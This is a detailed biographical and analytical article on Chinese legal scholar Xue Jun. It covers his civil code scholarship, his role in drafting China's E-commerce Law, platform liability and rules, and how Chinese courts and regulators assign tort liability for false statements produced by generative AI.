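# Xue Jun (薛军): career, work on Chinese e-commerce law, and the path to AI governance

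## Education, posts and civil law scholarship

Xue Jun (薛军) is a Chinese legal scholar and a professor at Peking University Law School. He trained in civil law and Roman law, first in China and then in Italy, and later turned to e-commerce law. He took part in drafting China's E-commerce Law, the 2018 statute on online trade, and he directs the university's E-commerce Law Research Center. His field matters beyond shopping sites because large platforms write and enforce rules for the merchants and consumers who use them, and Chinese courts and regulators now also have to decide who is responsible for harmful content produced by AI systems. Lawyers approach the AI question largely with concepts from platform law, which itself borrows from civil law.

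### Career

Peking University Law School's *Professor Xue Jun, Civil and Commercial Law* (2014) outlines his career. He received his first law degree from Zhongnan University of Politics and Law in Wuhan in 1996, then worked for a year at the Intermediate Court of Nantong, in Jiangsu province. He received a master's degree from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in 2000, was a visiting scholar at the University of Pisa in 2001, and completed a doctorate at the University of Rome Tor Vergata in 2005. He has worked at Peking University since July of that year.

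Sources disagree about which university in Rome awarded Xue's doctorate. The law school, Peking University School of Transnational Law and *Jun Xue*, his entry at Peking University's AI institute, all list Tor Vergata. Tongji University in Shanghai lists La Sapienza in *XUE Jun*, a page of its Sino-Italian Center on Administration of Justice, where Xue is honorary director. The three entries that list Tor Vergata may all go back to one CV, but his employer is still the better authority.

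He has also been a vice dean of Peking University Law School. The school's description of its e-commerce law program, *电子商务法专业方向* (E-commerce Law Track), lists him without the post in its April 2016 edition and as vice dean in its May 2018 and April 2024 editions, so he took office between the spring of 2016 and the spring of 2018. Whether he still holds the post is unclear. When a Fudan University delegation visited the school in July 2026, Fudan named two vice deans among the hosts, Liu Zhewei and Dai Xin, and did not mention Xue. This is weak evidence that he has left the post, since he may have missed the meeting.

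The 2018 edition adds that he was secretary general of the university's Law and Development Academy and an adviser on legislation to the Finance and Economic Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

### The research center

Peking University founded the center on 11 September 2013 as a "research base", an alliance of government, industry and universities that the law school describes as the first of its kind in China. In 2018 the university gave it special approval as a center in its own right. It supports a specialist track in the juris master, a professional law degree. The 2024 edition provides for about 12 students a year with a law degree and about 10 without one. Xue still headed the track in April 2025, according to the law school's list of program heads, *法律（非法学）各方向负责人及联系方式* (2025).

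In 2016 and 2018 students took a required course on how government agencies supervise e-commerce. By 2024 the school listed a different course in its place, on how companies comply with the law. It covered competition, data, advertising, pricing, livestreaming and platform labor, and practitioners shared the teaching. The two courses overlap in content, but the later one is taught from the company's perspective.

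Companies have had close ties to the center for most of its existence. The 2018 and 2024 editions both report extensive cooperation with government departments and internet firms, and list serving the industry as one of the center's aims. In 2016 the outside teachers included a legal vice president of Alibaba and lawyers from JD.com and Sina. By 2018 the school's list included the head of Tencent's research institute and legal managers from Tencent, JD.com, Sina and Sogou. Officials also taught there, including a Supreme People's Court judge and a deputy director from the research office of the legislative committee that Xue advised.

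So Xue was advising the legislature while he ran a center in which lawyers for the regulated companies taught. Such an arrangement teaches a scholar how platforms work, which outsiders seldom learn, but it also gives him reasons not to antagonize the companies. Funding would be a better guide to his independence than teaching lists, but none of the three editions gives a funding figure or names a donor. The published funding is for his civil law research. *私法立宪主义论* (On Private-Law Constitutionalism; Xue, 2008) and *中国民法典编纂* (Compiling China's Civil Code; Xue, 2015) acknowledge grants from the National Social Science Fund, a state program. Nothing here shows that the companies have shaped his conclusions. A better test is whether his positions on platforms ever go against the companies' interests.

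### Civil law, Roman law and tort

Civil law, in the sense relevant to Xue's work, is the law between private parties whom the legal system treats as equals. It covers property, contracts, family, inheritance and compensation for harm. The English term also refers to the group of legal systems, centered on continental Europe, that grew out of Roman law. Chinese private law borrows heavily from these systems. Roman law survives mainly through the books that Emperor Justinian commissioned in the sixth century, and European jurists built their private law on these books.

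Tort liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm one has wrongfully caused, even without a contract between the two sides. A driver who injures a pedestrian, for example, owes compensation in tort. The injured person usually has to show fault, damage and a causal link between them. But the law sometimes makes one person pay for what another did, as when an employer is liable for harm that employees cause in their work.

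Xue used this rule to show how untidy Chinese law had become. Under a 2003 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, an employee who caused harm deliberately or through gross negligence was jointly liable with the employer, and an employer who had paid could recover the money from the employee. The later Tort Liability Law provided for employers' liability but left out both points, so lawyers could argue either that the legislature had rejected them or that it had just not mentioned them. Disputes over platforms similarly raise the question of who is responsible for the acts of others, because a merchant or user does the harm and the company only runs the site.

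### What a civil code is for

Uncertainty of this kind was Xue's main practical argument for a civil code. He made it in the journal *中国法学* (China Legal Science) in 2015, when China had just restarted work on one, and he began with Justinian. In his reading, Justinian's project contained two different ideas of what a code is. The *Code* gathered the enactments of emperors, and the *Digest* gathered extracts from the classical jurists in fifty loosely arranged books. Both were collections where practitioners could look up the law. The *Institutes*, a short textbook with the force of law, set out the law itself for students under the headings of persons, things and actions.

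European codifiers later tended to write codes like textbooks. Napoleon wanted French farmers to be able to read his code by candlelight. Xue objects that a farmer may understand every word of an article and still not know how a court will apply it, so he will need a lawyer anyway. Xue therefore concludes that a code should serve the people who decide cases.

Xue therefore proposed that the drafters collect China's existing statutes on contract, property, tort, marriage and inheritance, remove the contradictions, and fill the gaps. He also wanted them to absorb whatever was sound in the Supreme People's Court's interpretations and repeal the rest. These interpretations are long sets of general rules rather than rulings in particular cases, and some in effect amended statutes. Xue wanted the court to stop issuing them and develop the law through its judgments. Failing that, he thought it should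 start afresh after the code was enacted and tie each new interpretation to a specific article.

He also opposed a German-style general part, an opening book of abstract rules meant to govern everything after it. He thought that judges rarely apply rules so remote from actual transactions, and that the abstraction tempts them to overlook differences between cases. He found support in recent codes abroad. The Dutch code of 1992 has a whole book on transport, and Germany moved consumer protection rules into its code in 2002. He wanted the legislature to enact all the books at once, to avoid years in which old and new rules applied side by side.

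Some of this reasoning came to Xue through two Italian jurists he had translated, and the 2015 article draws on both. Natalino Irti's essay on the "age of decodification" describes how special statutes multiply until the code governs only what is left over. Rodolfo Sacco advised codifiers to leave alone a system that citizens and jurists were used to. Xue's other translations include Pier Giuseppe Monateri's answers to questions about Chinese codification and, from English, H. F. Jolowicz and Barry Nicholas's historical introduction to Roman law.

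Other civil lawyers had defended the more systematic model years before. Yin (2006), in *民法典总则与民法典立法体系模式*, argued that a general part holds the institutions of a code together and that China's code should have one. Liang Huixing, who had led one of the main scholarly drafts, objected to a "loose, compilation-style" code in *中国大陆制定民法典的几个问题*. Xue quotes his reason for insisting on logical order, which is that people can learn such a code easily, so it can educate them. Xue seems to have the stronger argument about lay readers, but the case for a general part does not depend on them, because judges also benefit from a rule stated once for contracts, wills and other declarations. Xue partly concedes this when he proposes that courts apply contract rules by analogy to one-sided acts that have no rules of their own.

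The drafters disagreed most sharply about personality rights, which protect a person's life, health, reputation, likeness and privacy. Xue wanted to give them a chapter among the rules on natural persons. He argued that the material was too short for a book of its own, and he considered its location a formal matter of limited importance. Wang Liming, a professor at Renmin University, had already argued for a separate book in *人格权制度在中国民法典中的地位* (2003), because neither the rules on legal persons and capacity nor tort law could take its place. A year after Xue's article, in *人格权的积极确权模式探讨* (2016), Wang argued that the law was moving from protecting these rights after an injury to setting them out in advance, and that a separate book would not weaken tort law. Liang, who disagreed with Xue about compilation, sided with him against a separate book.

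Wang's side won when the legislature's draft gave personality rights their own book. Fang and Cao (2019), in *«民法典人格权编(草案)»的贡献与使命*, say this surprised many people and largely ended the dispute. The book remained in the Civil Code of 2020, whose contents Ge (2021) describes in *中国法における人格権の発展（1949年～2020年）*. Xue also lost on two other points, because the code has a general part with abstract rules on legal acts and the legislature enacted that part separately, in 2017.

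### Consent and private power

Two of Xue's earlier articles, both in *法学研究* (Chinese Journal of Law), deal with consent and bear more directly on his later work. The first, *利他合同的基本理论问题* (2006), concerns contracts for the benefit of a third party. Suppose a father pays a company to deliver a piano to his daughter. If the piano never arrives, can she sue even though she signed nothing? Under Roman law she could not, because nobody could make a contract for someone else's benefit. Early modern jurists, influenced by natural law, allowed the claim if she had accepted the benefit. Later theory dropped that condition and let the contract take effect for her directly. Xue thought China should introduce such contracts in the future civil code rather than read them into Article 64 of the old Contract Law.

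Under the opposing view, the third party must accept the benefit first, since nobody should acquire even a benefit without agreeing to it. *意思自治与法律行为涉他效力的模式选择* (2008), an article in the journal of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, proposes a compromise in which the benefit arises at once but the third party may refuse it. This meets the objection with little drawback, because a third party who can refuse the benefit has lost nothing.

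Xue's 2008 article on private-law constitutionalism, written when he was an associate professor, addresses the harder question of imposing burdens on others. He took the term from the Italian legal philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli. Xue uses "constitutionalism" to mean the demand that law restrain arbitrary power, whether or not a document called a constitution exists. Traditional theory applies this demand only to the state, because a government can impose duties on people who object. A private party needs the other side's agreement, and the theory holds that there is no power to restrain where people have agreed.

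Xue's first argument against this concerns the structure of rights. If A has a right against B, B must do as A requires, as with a command. When everybody holds a right equally, such as the right not to be injured, the effect cancels out. But the distribution of rights acquired by bargaining depends on each side's strength. Where one side has a lasting, structural advantage, the weaker party stays subject to the stronger.

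He calls consent a "sparse barrier". People often agree to terms they don't understand, since the other side has good reason to withhold information and fraud law catches only extreme cases. Others understand the terms and think them unfair but sign anyway, because they depend on other people for food, housing and work and can rarely refuse in practice. So even if individuals are the best judges of their own interests, they may be unable to defend them.

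Xue wants to keep freedom of contract but limit it where a stronger party uses it to invade the basic freedom of a weaker one, without having the state run the economy. He says labor, consumer protection and antitrust law already limit it in this way. But he doubts that national law will be enough, because businesses can move to countries with laxer rules, and he calls for global restraints.

Economists answer that people enter a voluntary exchange only if they expect to gain from it. Xue replies that this does not settle how the parties divide the gain. A laborer who earns one loaf of bread for a day's work is better off than with no bread, but the bargain may still be grossly unfair. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the article gives judges no measure of how large or how lasting an advantage must be before the law should step in. A defender of freedom of contract can fairly say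 that, without one, courts will replace the parties' idea of a good bargain with their own.

In 2012 Peking University Press published his book *批判民法学的理论建构* (The Theoretical Construction of Critical Civil Law Scholarship). The book won a second prize in the Ministry of Education's research awards, according to Peking University Law School's list of honors for 2015.

The 2008 article uses employers, sellers and multinational companies as its examples and does not discuss online platforms, but its argument closely fits the position of merchants on a large online marketplace. They accept the operator's rules with a click, have no real chance to negotiate them, and may lose most of their customers if they leave. The operator both writes the rules and punishes those who break them.

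## Drafting the E-commerce Law and regulating platform rules

### Xue's part in the drafting

The Financial and Economic Committee of the National People's Congress began work on an e-commerce law at the end of 2013, a few months after Peking University founded its research base. The committee's team finished a draft in November 2016, and the legislature's Standing Committee gave it a first reading that December. Chinese bills usually pass after three readings, but this one took four, and the Standing Committee adopted it on 31 August 2018.

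Xue recounts in *中国の電子商取引立法における主要課題* (Main Issues in China's E-commerce Legislation; Xue, 2018) that he joined the early research for the law and that the committee invited him to serve as an expert adviser. Peking University Law School's *The E-commerce Law Drafting Group Sent a Letter of Thanks* reports that the committee authorized the school and its research base to take part in the legislative work, and that they submitted a legislative outline to the drafting group. The group later wrote to thank them and stated that some of Xue's advice had gone into the draft. The letter is good evidence that the drafters listened to him, but letters of thanks tend to be generous and the school's account does not identify the advice, so he cannot be credited with any particular article on this basis.

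The 2018 article shows more reliably what he thought at the time. It began as a talk at the University of Tokyo in January 2017 and mostly defends the first-reading draft. Some critics complained that the draft ignored the "sharing economy". Xue answered that the term is a descriptive label with no fixed legal meaning, and that lawyers should look at each transaction. In his view, hiring a bicycle by the hour through an app is a lease concluded online, so the law applies. Someone who occasionally lets a spare room, or takes a passenger along for petrol money, is not running a business, and ordinary civil law is enough. A driver who works through a ride-hailing app every day is a merchant, and the company behind the app is a platform operator. If the company owns the cars and employs the drivers, it is selling transport itself.

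Other critics thought the draft defined platforms too narrowly. Xue wanted a narrow definition because a platform operator can argue that it is only a third party to the sale. A company outside the definition cannot use that defense, and a court may well treat it as a party to the transaction.

He made a similar argument about counterfeits and other infringements of intellectual property. Chinese law had borrowed a "safe harbor" from the United States, under which a company that only hosts other people's material does not have to check it in advance but must remove it once a rights holder complains. The draft added a counter-notice, so that a merchant who declared the goods lawful could have them restored. Xue compared the operator to a setter in volleyball, who just passes the ball on. He accepted the safe harbor for pure intermediaries, but he argued that a marketplace that recommends products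 and takes a percentage of each sale is more than that, and that its liability should depend on the role it actually plays. He also suggested that operators set up insurance funds to compensate rights holders early.

These positions would cost the companies money. Given how many of their lawyers taught at his center, that counts in favor of his independence.

### When a platform shares liability

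Article 38 of the E-commerce Law sets out when a platform operator is liable for harm that a merchant causes to consumers. Under its first paragraph, the operator is jointly liable with the merchant if it knew or should have known that the merchant's goods were unsafe, or that the merchant was otherwise violating consumers' rights, and did not take the necessary measures. The consumer can then claim the whole loss from either the operator or the merchant. Under the second paragraph, which concerns goods and services that affect life or health, an operator bears "corresponding liability" (相应的责任) for the harm if it fails to check the merchant's qualifications or fails in its duty to keep consumers safe.

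The legislature chose that phrase at the last moment. The third draft made the operator jointly liable in these cases, and the fourth reduced this to supplementary liability, which covers only what the consumer cannot recover from the merchant. Cao (2018), in *E-commerce draft weighs platforms' liability*, reported that the change started a debate among lawmakers and legal experts. On 30 August critics urged the legislature to strengthen the clause to protect consumers and keep operators from becoming too powerful. The Standing Committee passed the law the next day with the new wording.

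The word "corresponding" does not specify the kind of liability. Ni and Ding (2025), in *电商平台经营者违反安全保障义务的"相应责任"解构*, found that courts read it in four ways. The table applies each reading to a case in which a consumer has lost 100,000 yuan and the court puts the operator's contribution at 30 percent.

| Reading | What the consumer can claim from the operator | A court that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | The whole 100,000 yuan | Changsha, in a traffic accident case |
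| Supplementary liability | All or part of what the merchant cannot pay | Shenzhen, which set the operator's part at half of the shortfall |
| Liability by share | 30,000 yuan, with the other 70,000 due from the merchant | Harbin, which set the operator's share at 30 percent |
| Proportional joint liability | Up to 30,000 yuan, while the merchant owes the full 100,000 | Yingkou, which made two platforms jointly liable for about 196,000 of 280,000 yuan |

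The choice matters most when the merchant has disappeared or has no money. Ni and Ding prefer proportional joint liability because the merchant deliberately causes all of the harm, while the operator carelessly contributes to part of it. Zhang (2026), in *多数人侵权责任的规范困境与出路*, still lists "corresponding" liability among the open problems of Chinese tort law.

In 2018, Xue wrote that the safety duty behind the second paragraph arises because an operator opens a space in which the public trades. The operator must therefore keep that space safe and monitor it, much as civil law requires of anyone who opens premises to the public, but only as far as its capacity to manage and monitor allows. A court that followed him would ask what the operator could have caught. For example, an operator can fairly easily catch a restaurant's forged food license at registration, but not a single spoiled meal.

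This helps decide when an operator is at fault, but it does not determine how much the operator then owes, the point on which courts disagree. Xue wrote before the fourth reading and does not appear to have published an interpretation of the final wording.

### Makers and enforcers of rules

In 2018, Xue was already uneasy about the power of platforms over merchants. Companies such as Alibaba and JD.com had annual sales of hundreds of billions of yuan or more and hosted millions of merchants. He thought the law could no longer treat them as ordinary private parties and called them "quasi-public" enterprises. Consumers had fairly good protection against unfair standard terms, partly through the work of China's consumer association, but small merchants had much less. His example was Alibaba, which had kept its merchants from joining sales promotions at JD.com and Vipshop. The two rivals complained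 to the regulator and got no substantive answer.

He later took up the problem in *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*, a presentation for UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on harmonizing trade law. The presentation starts from Articles 32 and 33 of the E-commerce Law. Article 32 requires platform operators to draw up their service agreements and trading rules under principles of openness, fairness and impartiality. The rules must set out rights and duties concerning joining and leaving the platform, the quality of goods and services, consumer protection and personal information. Article 33 requires operators to keep the rules, or a link to them, in a conspicuous place on the homepage, where merchants and consumers can read and download them in full. Under Article 34, operators must invite public comment before changing their rules, and a merchant who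 rejects a change may leave.

In Xue's assessment of these duties, operators do publish their rules, but some practical problems remain. Public consultation on changes has become a "mere formality", and operators alter their rules often and arbitrarily. When they charge merchants penalties or restrict their shops, they often fail to explain the facts behind the decision, and the merchant's right to appeal is poorly protected. Some operators also use their rules to interfere with merchants' freedom to set prices.

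Finally, he finds that competition for consumers leads platform operators to treat merchants unfairly, giving buyers too much at the merchants' expense. The typical case is the "only refund" rule, which lets buyers get their money back and keep the goods.

The slides contain no figures or names of offending companies, so these findings rest on Xue's knowledge of the field. But the findings match the problems that Chinese regulators had recently addressed in new rules, which the slides also present.

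He raised this with a trade law audience because he expects platform rules to become the main "living law" of international trade, meaning the rules traders actually follow. A foreign merchant on a Chinese marketplace is subject to the platform's rules, and a Chinese court reviewing their validity may also consider China's competition law and public policy, which the merchant may know nothing about.

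### A forced refund, from rule to appeal

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Cyberspace Administration of China responded by jointly issuing the Platform Rules Measures. Xue sets out the main articles in English. To see how they fit together, suppose a marketplace plans a rule that gives buyers who complain about items under 100 yuan an immediate refund from the merchant's account, without requiring them to return the item.

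Before it adopts the rule, the operator must invite opinions in a conspicuous place on its homepage and allow enough time for replies (Article 10). Because the rule affects merchants' material interests, Article 17 also requires regular consultation through means such as meetings and questionnaires. If a lamp seller objects that some buyers will invent defects to get free lamps, Article 11 requires the operator to record the opinion truthfully. The operator must adopt reasonable opinions as appropriate and give reasons for rejecting the rest. It must keep the file for at least three years, so an inspector can later check whether it seriously considered the objections. Once the rule is in force, Article 9 requires the operator to provide a search function, so the seller can find the refund clause even if the text is very long.

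Even after careful consultation, an operator could not require merchants to give refunds without returns. Article 27 forbids operators to compel merchants, directly or indirectly, to bear after-sales burdens of this kind. The word "indirectly" matters because an operator could call its refund policy voluntary and then push merchants who decline it down the search results. Merchants may still choose to offer such refunds, which makes sense when the return postage costs more than the item. Article 27 also bans forcing merchants to buy services they do not need, join promotions, sell on only one platform, or sell below cost in a way that disrupts competition.

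Suppose the operator still applies the rule. A buyer complains that a 60-yuan lamp is dimmer than it looked in the photograph, and the system takes 60 yuan from the seller's account, so the seller loses both the lamp and the money. Article 19 requires the operator to tell the seller what the violation was, give the reasons and basis for the measure, and provide a convenient way to complain. If the seller sends in the lamp's specifications and software rejects the complaint, the seller can demand that a person decide. The operator must comply and report the result promptly. If that person finds that the refund rested only on the forbidden rule, the operator should return the 60 yuan. Otherwise the seller can go to the market regulator or to court, though few sellers will do so over such a small sum.

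The right to human review is limited to the complaint, and software may still make the original deduction alone. The merchant has to ask for the review, and can do so only if the operator handled the complaint solely by technical means. Article 19 sets no deadline in days and does not require a reviewer from outside the company.

### Freedom for platforms, and weak procedures

Many Chinese scholars would give platform operators more freedom. In *中国における電子商取引に関する監督管理の概観* (2018), Shen Kui, a colleague of Xue's at Peking University, partly credits light regulation for the growth of Chinese online trade. Trade rose from 8.1 trillion yuan in 2012 to 20.2 trillion in 2016, while the government supported the market and did not strictly apply its older trading rules. An article in Beihang University's social science journal, *《电子商务法》平台责任"管道化"问题及其反思*, argues that the E-commerce Law is turning platforms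 into "pipes". For example, operators may not delete reviews, so they lose one way to counter paid praise and malicious criticism.

Liu Quan, of the Central University of Finance and Economics, accepts part of this case in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*. He argues that platforms' private power limits the harm merchants do to others and makes up for what government cannot regulate. But because operators can easily abuse that power, he wants minimum standards of fairness for the procedure and content of their rules, with review by the courts. Xue takes a similar position, objecting to how operators use their power over rules but not proposing to take it away.

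The case for generous refunds is harder to answer. Xiao (2022), in *信息利益视野下电商平台消费者保护责任立法的完善*, found that consumers very rarely obtain compensation from platforms in court, even though the statutes look strict. A quick refund from the platform may be the only remedy most buyers ever use. Xue replies in the slides that China's consumer protection law is already well established, so merchants now need more attention. If Xiao is right, this reply is weak, because consumers who cannot enforce their legal rights still need refunds.

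Xue's point about competition is stronger. The operator wins customers with refunds that the merchant pays for, so it has little reason to be careful about who deserves one. Article 27 does not stop an operator from paying for such refunds itself.

Critics on the other side doubt that procedural duties can bind a platform at all. *论平台经营者不合理限制交易的法律规制*, an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, finds that the ordinary controls on standard terms had little effect. Duties to draw attention to harsh terms had weakened, judges found the fairness principle hard to apply, and official review of platforms' filed rules achieved little. The paper considers Article 35 of the E-commerce Law more promising, since it prohibits unreasonable restrictions on merchants, with fines for violations.

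Xue's own finding that the consultation duty in the 2018 law had become a formality supports these critics. The Platform Rules Measures also require written reasons and a file, but the operator still decides which opinions are reasonable. Xue classes Article 17 and Articles 34 to 36 as "soft law". Articles 34 to 36 encourage outside review and annual compliance reports, and let regulators offer expert opinions. The right to leave does not help much either, because Xue's 2008 argument about the limits of consent applies to any merchant with most of its customers on one marketplace.

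Xue does not answer this objection directly in the slides. His best answer would be Article 27, because an outright ban works even if nobody reads the comments. But a ban works best against practices regulators already know. To challenge a new one, merchants have to rely on a general clause about "other acts" and show that the restriction is unreasonable.

### The 2026 draft amendment

On 4 July 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the E-commerce Law, *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）*. Officials from the two agencies told the news agency Xinhua that platform operators are both businesses and managers of the online market, which is close to Xue's description of them.

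Most of the changes for platforms concern penalties. The present law caps fines on platforms at 2 million yuan. *以严法明规促进平台经济健康发展* (2026), a Xinhua commentary, describes this cap as ill-suited to platforms of such different sizes. The draft raises the maximum to 5 million yuan for serious breaches of Article 35 or 38. In exceptionally serious cases, national regulators could fine an operator up to 5 percent of its turnover in the previous year. Xie Yaowen of China University of Political Science and Law defends turnover-based fines in *回应平台经济新发展 完善数字市场治理规则* (2026), arguing that fixed fines do not deter large companies when both the harm and the profit from a violation grow with the size of the business.

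The draft does not change the wording of Article 38, so courts would still have to decide what "corresponding" liability means. It also leaves Articles 32 to 34 unchanged. The turnover fine applies to four named articles "and other provisions", but none of the four covers how operators make their rules, so it is unclear whether an operator that only pretends to consult its merchants would face the fine.

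The draft also extends the definition of a platform operator to cover companies that generate orders, and it ties each operator's duties to the services it provides. According to Xie, the existing definition fits online shopping malls better than video and social media platforms that steer viewers to a purchase. Critics had made much the same complaint about the first draft, and Xue rejected it in 2018. The critics seem to have been right about this, although Xue's approach also matched duties to the operator's actual role.

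The Shanghai lawyer Liu Chunquan argues in *电商平台制度要适应AI的发展趋势* (2026) that the amendment should go further. Some platforms organize production, storage and delivery and leave the merchant only the shopfront. Liu wants regulators to look past this arrangement and decide whether such a platform should be liable as a producer or seller.

The public could comment on the draft until 4 August 2026. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade notes in *China's proposed amendments to its 2019 E-Commerce Law* that the Chinese authorities had given no timetable for finishing the text. The two agencies plan to revise the draft based on the comments and have promised to press for early adoption. Xue does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

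## From platform liability to generative AI

A marketplace operator can point to the merchant who caused the harm, but a company that runs a chatbot has no such third party. If the chatbot falsely tells a user that a lawyer has been to prison, the user only asked a question and no person wrote the false statement. Chinese lawyers therefore disagree about how to classify the company legally. It could be a content producer, which is directly liable for what it publishes, as a newspaper is; a network service provider, the category in Chinese tort law for companies that carry or host what their users post; or something new, whose duties courts have to work out from general principles.

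### One false answer

Suppose the chatbot first gives the false answer on 1 March. The lawyer complains to the company on 10 March, and on 20 March the chatbot is still repeating the claim.

If the company is a content producer, it can be liable from 1 March, and the lawyer can sue without complaining first. He normally still has to show fault, because Chinese tort law does not make publishers liable for every error. He can do so by pointing to the company's own conduct, such as releasing a model that invents criminal records without adding any check on such answers. If he does complain, the company must stop the model from repeating the false claim, and the complaint helps prove in court that the company knew about it.

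If the company is a network service provider, the notice rule in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, often called the safe harbor, applies. A provider that does not promptly take necessary measures after a complaint shares liability with the user for the further harm. So the company would owe nothing for the first nine days, but it would be liable for harm that occurred after it had reasonable time to react. Article 1197 makes an exception for a provider that knew or should have known of the infringement even without a complaint. The notice rule fits this case awkwardly because it is written for infringements committed by users, and here the user did nothing wrong.

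On the third view, a court asks what this particular company could reasonably have done. Liability might begin on 1 March if a cheap filter would have caught the answer, or some days after 10 March if only a complaint could have alerted the company. This approach is flexible, but neither side can easily predict the result.

### The Generative AI Measures

China's main regulation on the subject seems closer to the first view. The Cyberspace Administration and six other departments issued the Generative AI Measures in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. The Measures cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, including through a programming interface, but not laboratories that don't offer their systems to the public. Under Article 9, providers are responsible as "producers of online information content". Article 4 forbids them to infringe other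 people's reputation or privacy and requires them to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable.

Other articles look more like the notice rule. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the regulator. Article 15 requires a convenient channel for complaints, with a published procedure and time limits.

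Regulators enforce all of these duties. Article 21 provides for warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service, but no article entitles victims to compensation. A court can therefore accept that a provider is a content producer for regulatory purposes and still treat it differently in a tort case. In practice, the Measures serve as a standard of care. According to Liu Ruya of *Workers' Daily*, courts repeatedly cite them in judgments on false AI answers and can find a provider at fault for neglecting the duties they contain.

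### Li Xiaoliang and Baidu

The example of the lawyer is close to a real case. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that the search engine Baidu linked his name with words such as "sentenced". Baidu's AI answer then falsely stated that he had received three years in prison for causing an explosion. It cited search results and appeared beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. *Legal Daily* (2026) reports that Li sent a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through a Baidu hotline and a Beijing government hotline, but the central claim never disappeared completely. He sued for its deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's homepage for eight months, 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, and damages for distress.

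Baidu argued that AI hallucinations, meaning plausible statements with no basis in fact, are unforeseeable accidents of a young technology, and that a neutral supplier of technology should not be liable for them. It lost after a trial and an appeal. According to a commentary by Zhao Ang in *Workers' Daily*, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reasoned that the service had actively gathered and processed the information and displayed it publicly, which made the provider a content producer and publisher with a higher duty to check content and control risks. The court ordered a written apology but no damages, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps.

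The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in what the same newspaper calls the country's first hallucination case. A man named Liang, whose relative was sitting the university entrance exam, got wrong information about a university from a chatbot. When he challenged it, the chatbot generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. He sued the developer for the money and lost. The court held that providers must strictly screen out illegal content, but that no law clearly requires them to review everything else for accuracy, and that the available technology could not do this anyway. It found that the developer was not at fault because it had warned users about errors.

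The two rulings are compatible. Liang was a user, so the warning reached him, and he could have checked the answer elsewhere. Li was the subject of the answer, and a warning to other people did little to protect his reputation. His case is limited as support for the content producer theory because he had complained many times and the claim about him remained, so Baidu would probably have lost under the notice rule too. Only a case in which the claimant sued without complaining first would properly test the theory.

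Users who spread a false answer are liable separately. In a case the Beijing Internet Court described in March 2026, the holder of a social media account used AI to write a video script about a livestreamer who had died. The video alleged that the streamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts against medical advice. The court held that the account holder had a duty to check the allegation before publishing it, and ordered an apology and compensation to the streamer's agency.

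### The Supreme People's Court's answer

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on the Lawful Trial of Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 24 articles of guidance for all Chinese courts. Article 3 makes fault the basis of liability unless a statute expressly provides for presumed fault or for liability without fault. In judging fault, courts should consider how autonomous the system is, what precautions the company took and what was technically possible.

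Article 7 adapts the notice rule. When a model produces content that harms someone's reputation or privacy and the victim notifies the provider, the provider is liable if it fails to take timely measures, such as stopping the output. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. If a user deliberately tricks the model into producing the content, the user is liable, and the provider can be liable too if it does not act on a notice. The wording leaves unclear whether a provider that fails to act is also liable for harm from before the notice. Article 1195 of the Civil Code limits a provider's liability to the additional harm caused by its failure to act, but Article 7's sentence on automatically generated content refers only to "the harm caused".

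Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended this approach in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers can't foresee every prompt, and the volume of output is too large for them to check each answer in advance. But they know what to look for once they receive a complaint.

This is convincing for chatbots in general but less so for false accusations. A company cannot predict every question, but it can predict that people will search for names, and it could apply a stricter check to any answer that attributes a crime to a named person. However, such a check would also suppress some true reports of convictions.

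The Opinions are closer to the network service provider view than the Nanjing judgment was. *People's Court Daily*, the court's newspaper, reports that the drafters thought harm by generative AI was similar enough to ordinary online infringement to apply the safe harbor by analogy. But the court's adjudication committee did not want companies to profit without responsibility, so it left open applying Article 1197 to a provider that ignores an obvious infringement. In the example, such a provider could be liable from 1 March after all.

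Under Article 8, *China Youth Daily* explains, a court can also order an AI provider to act promptly, before trial, if delay would cause the victim harm that is hard to repair. Neither article defines a good remedy. In September 2026, a NetEase headline reported that Li had received Baidu's apology and that the AI now seemed to be blocking his name. If so, the AI no longer repeats the false claim, but potential clients also can't use it to find Li, who is a lawyer.

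### Xue's public record on AI

Xue has left very little on record about any of this. His entry at Peking University's AI institute lists his fields as civil and commercial law, Roman law and Western legal history, with no mention of research on AI. The closest his UNCITRAL slides come to the subject is a merchant's right to have a person review a complaint that software has handled. There is no known article, interview or talk by him on generative AI, and no known comment on the 2023 draft of the Generative AI Measures, the hallucination cases, AI agents or a general AI law. He may well have discussed these topics at events that left no accessible text.

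His work on platforms leaves open whether an AI company should be liable for its model's answers. A lawyer could use his 2018 argument, that liability should follow a marketplace's actual role, to treat the company as a producer, because its model generates the answer, or to argue that it should not be liable, because nobody there knows of the answer until someone complains. In 2015 he wanted the Supreme People's Court to stop issuing general rules like the Opinions, but he does not appear to have commented on the Opinions themselves.

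### Where other civil lawyers part

Other scholars have addressed the question directly. Cheng Xiao's article on liability for generative AI that harms reputation opened the March 2026 issue of the law journal *Caijing Faxue*, and three other scholars have taken positions that lead to different results.

Xu Wei, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, argues in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* (2024) that the notice rule applies directly to generative AI. He reads the rule as a ground for holding a provider liable, so he sees no need for an analogy. Many lawyers think of it instead as a protection for intermediaries, which would have to be extended to cover a company that generates content itself. *People's Court Daily* describes the Opinions as applying Article 1195 "by reference" rather than directly.

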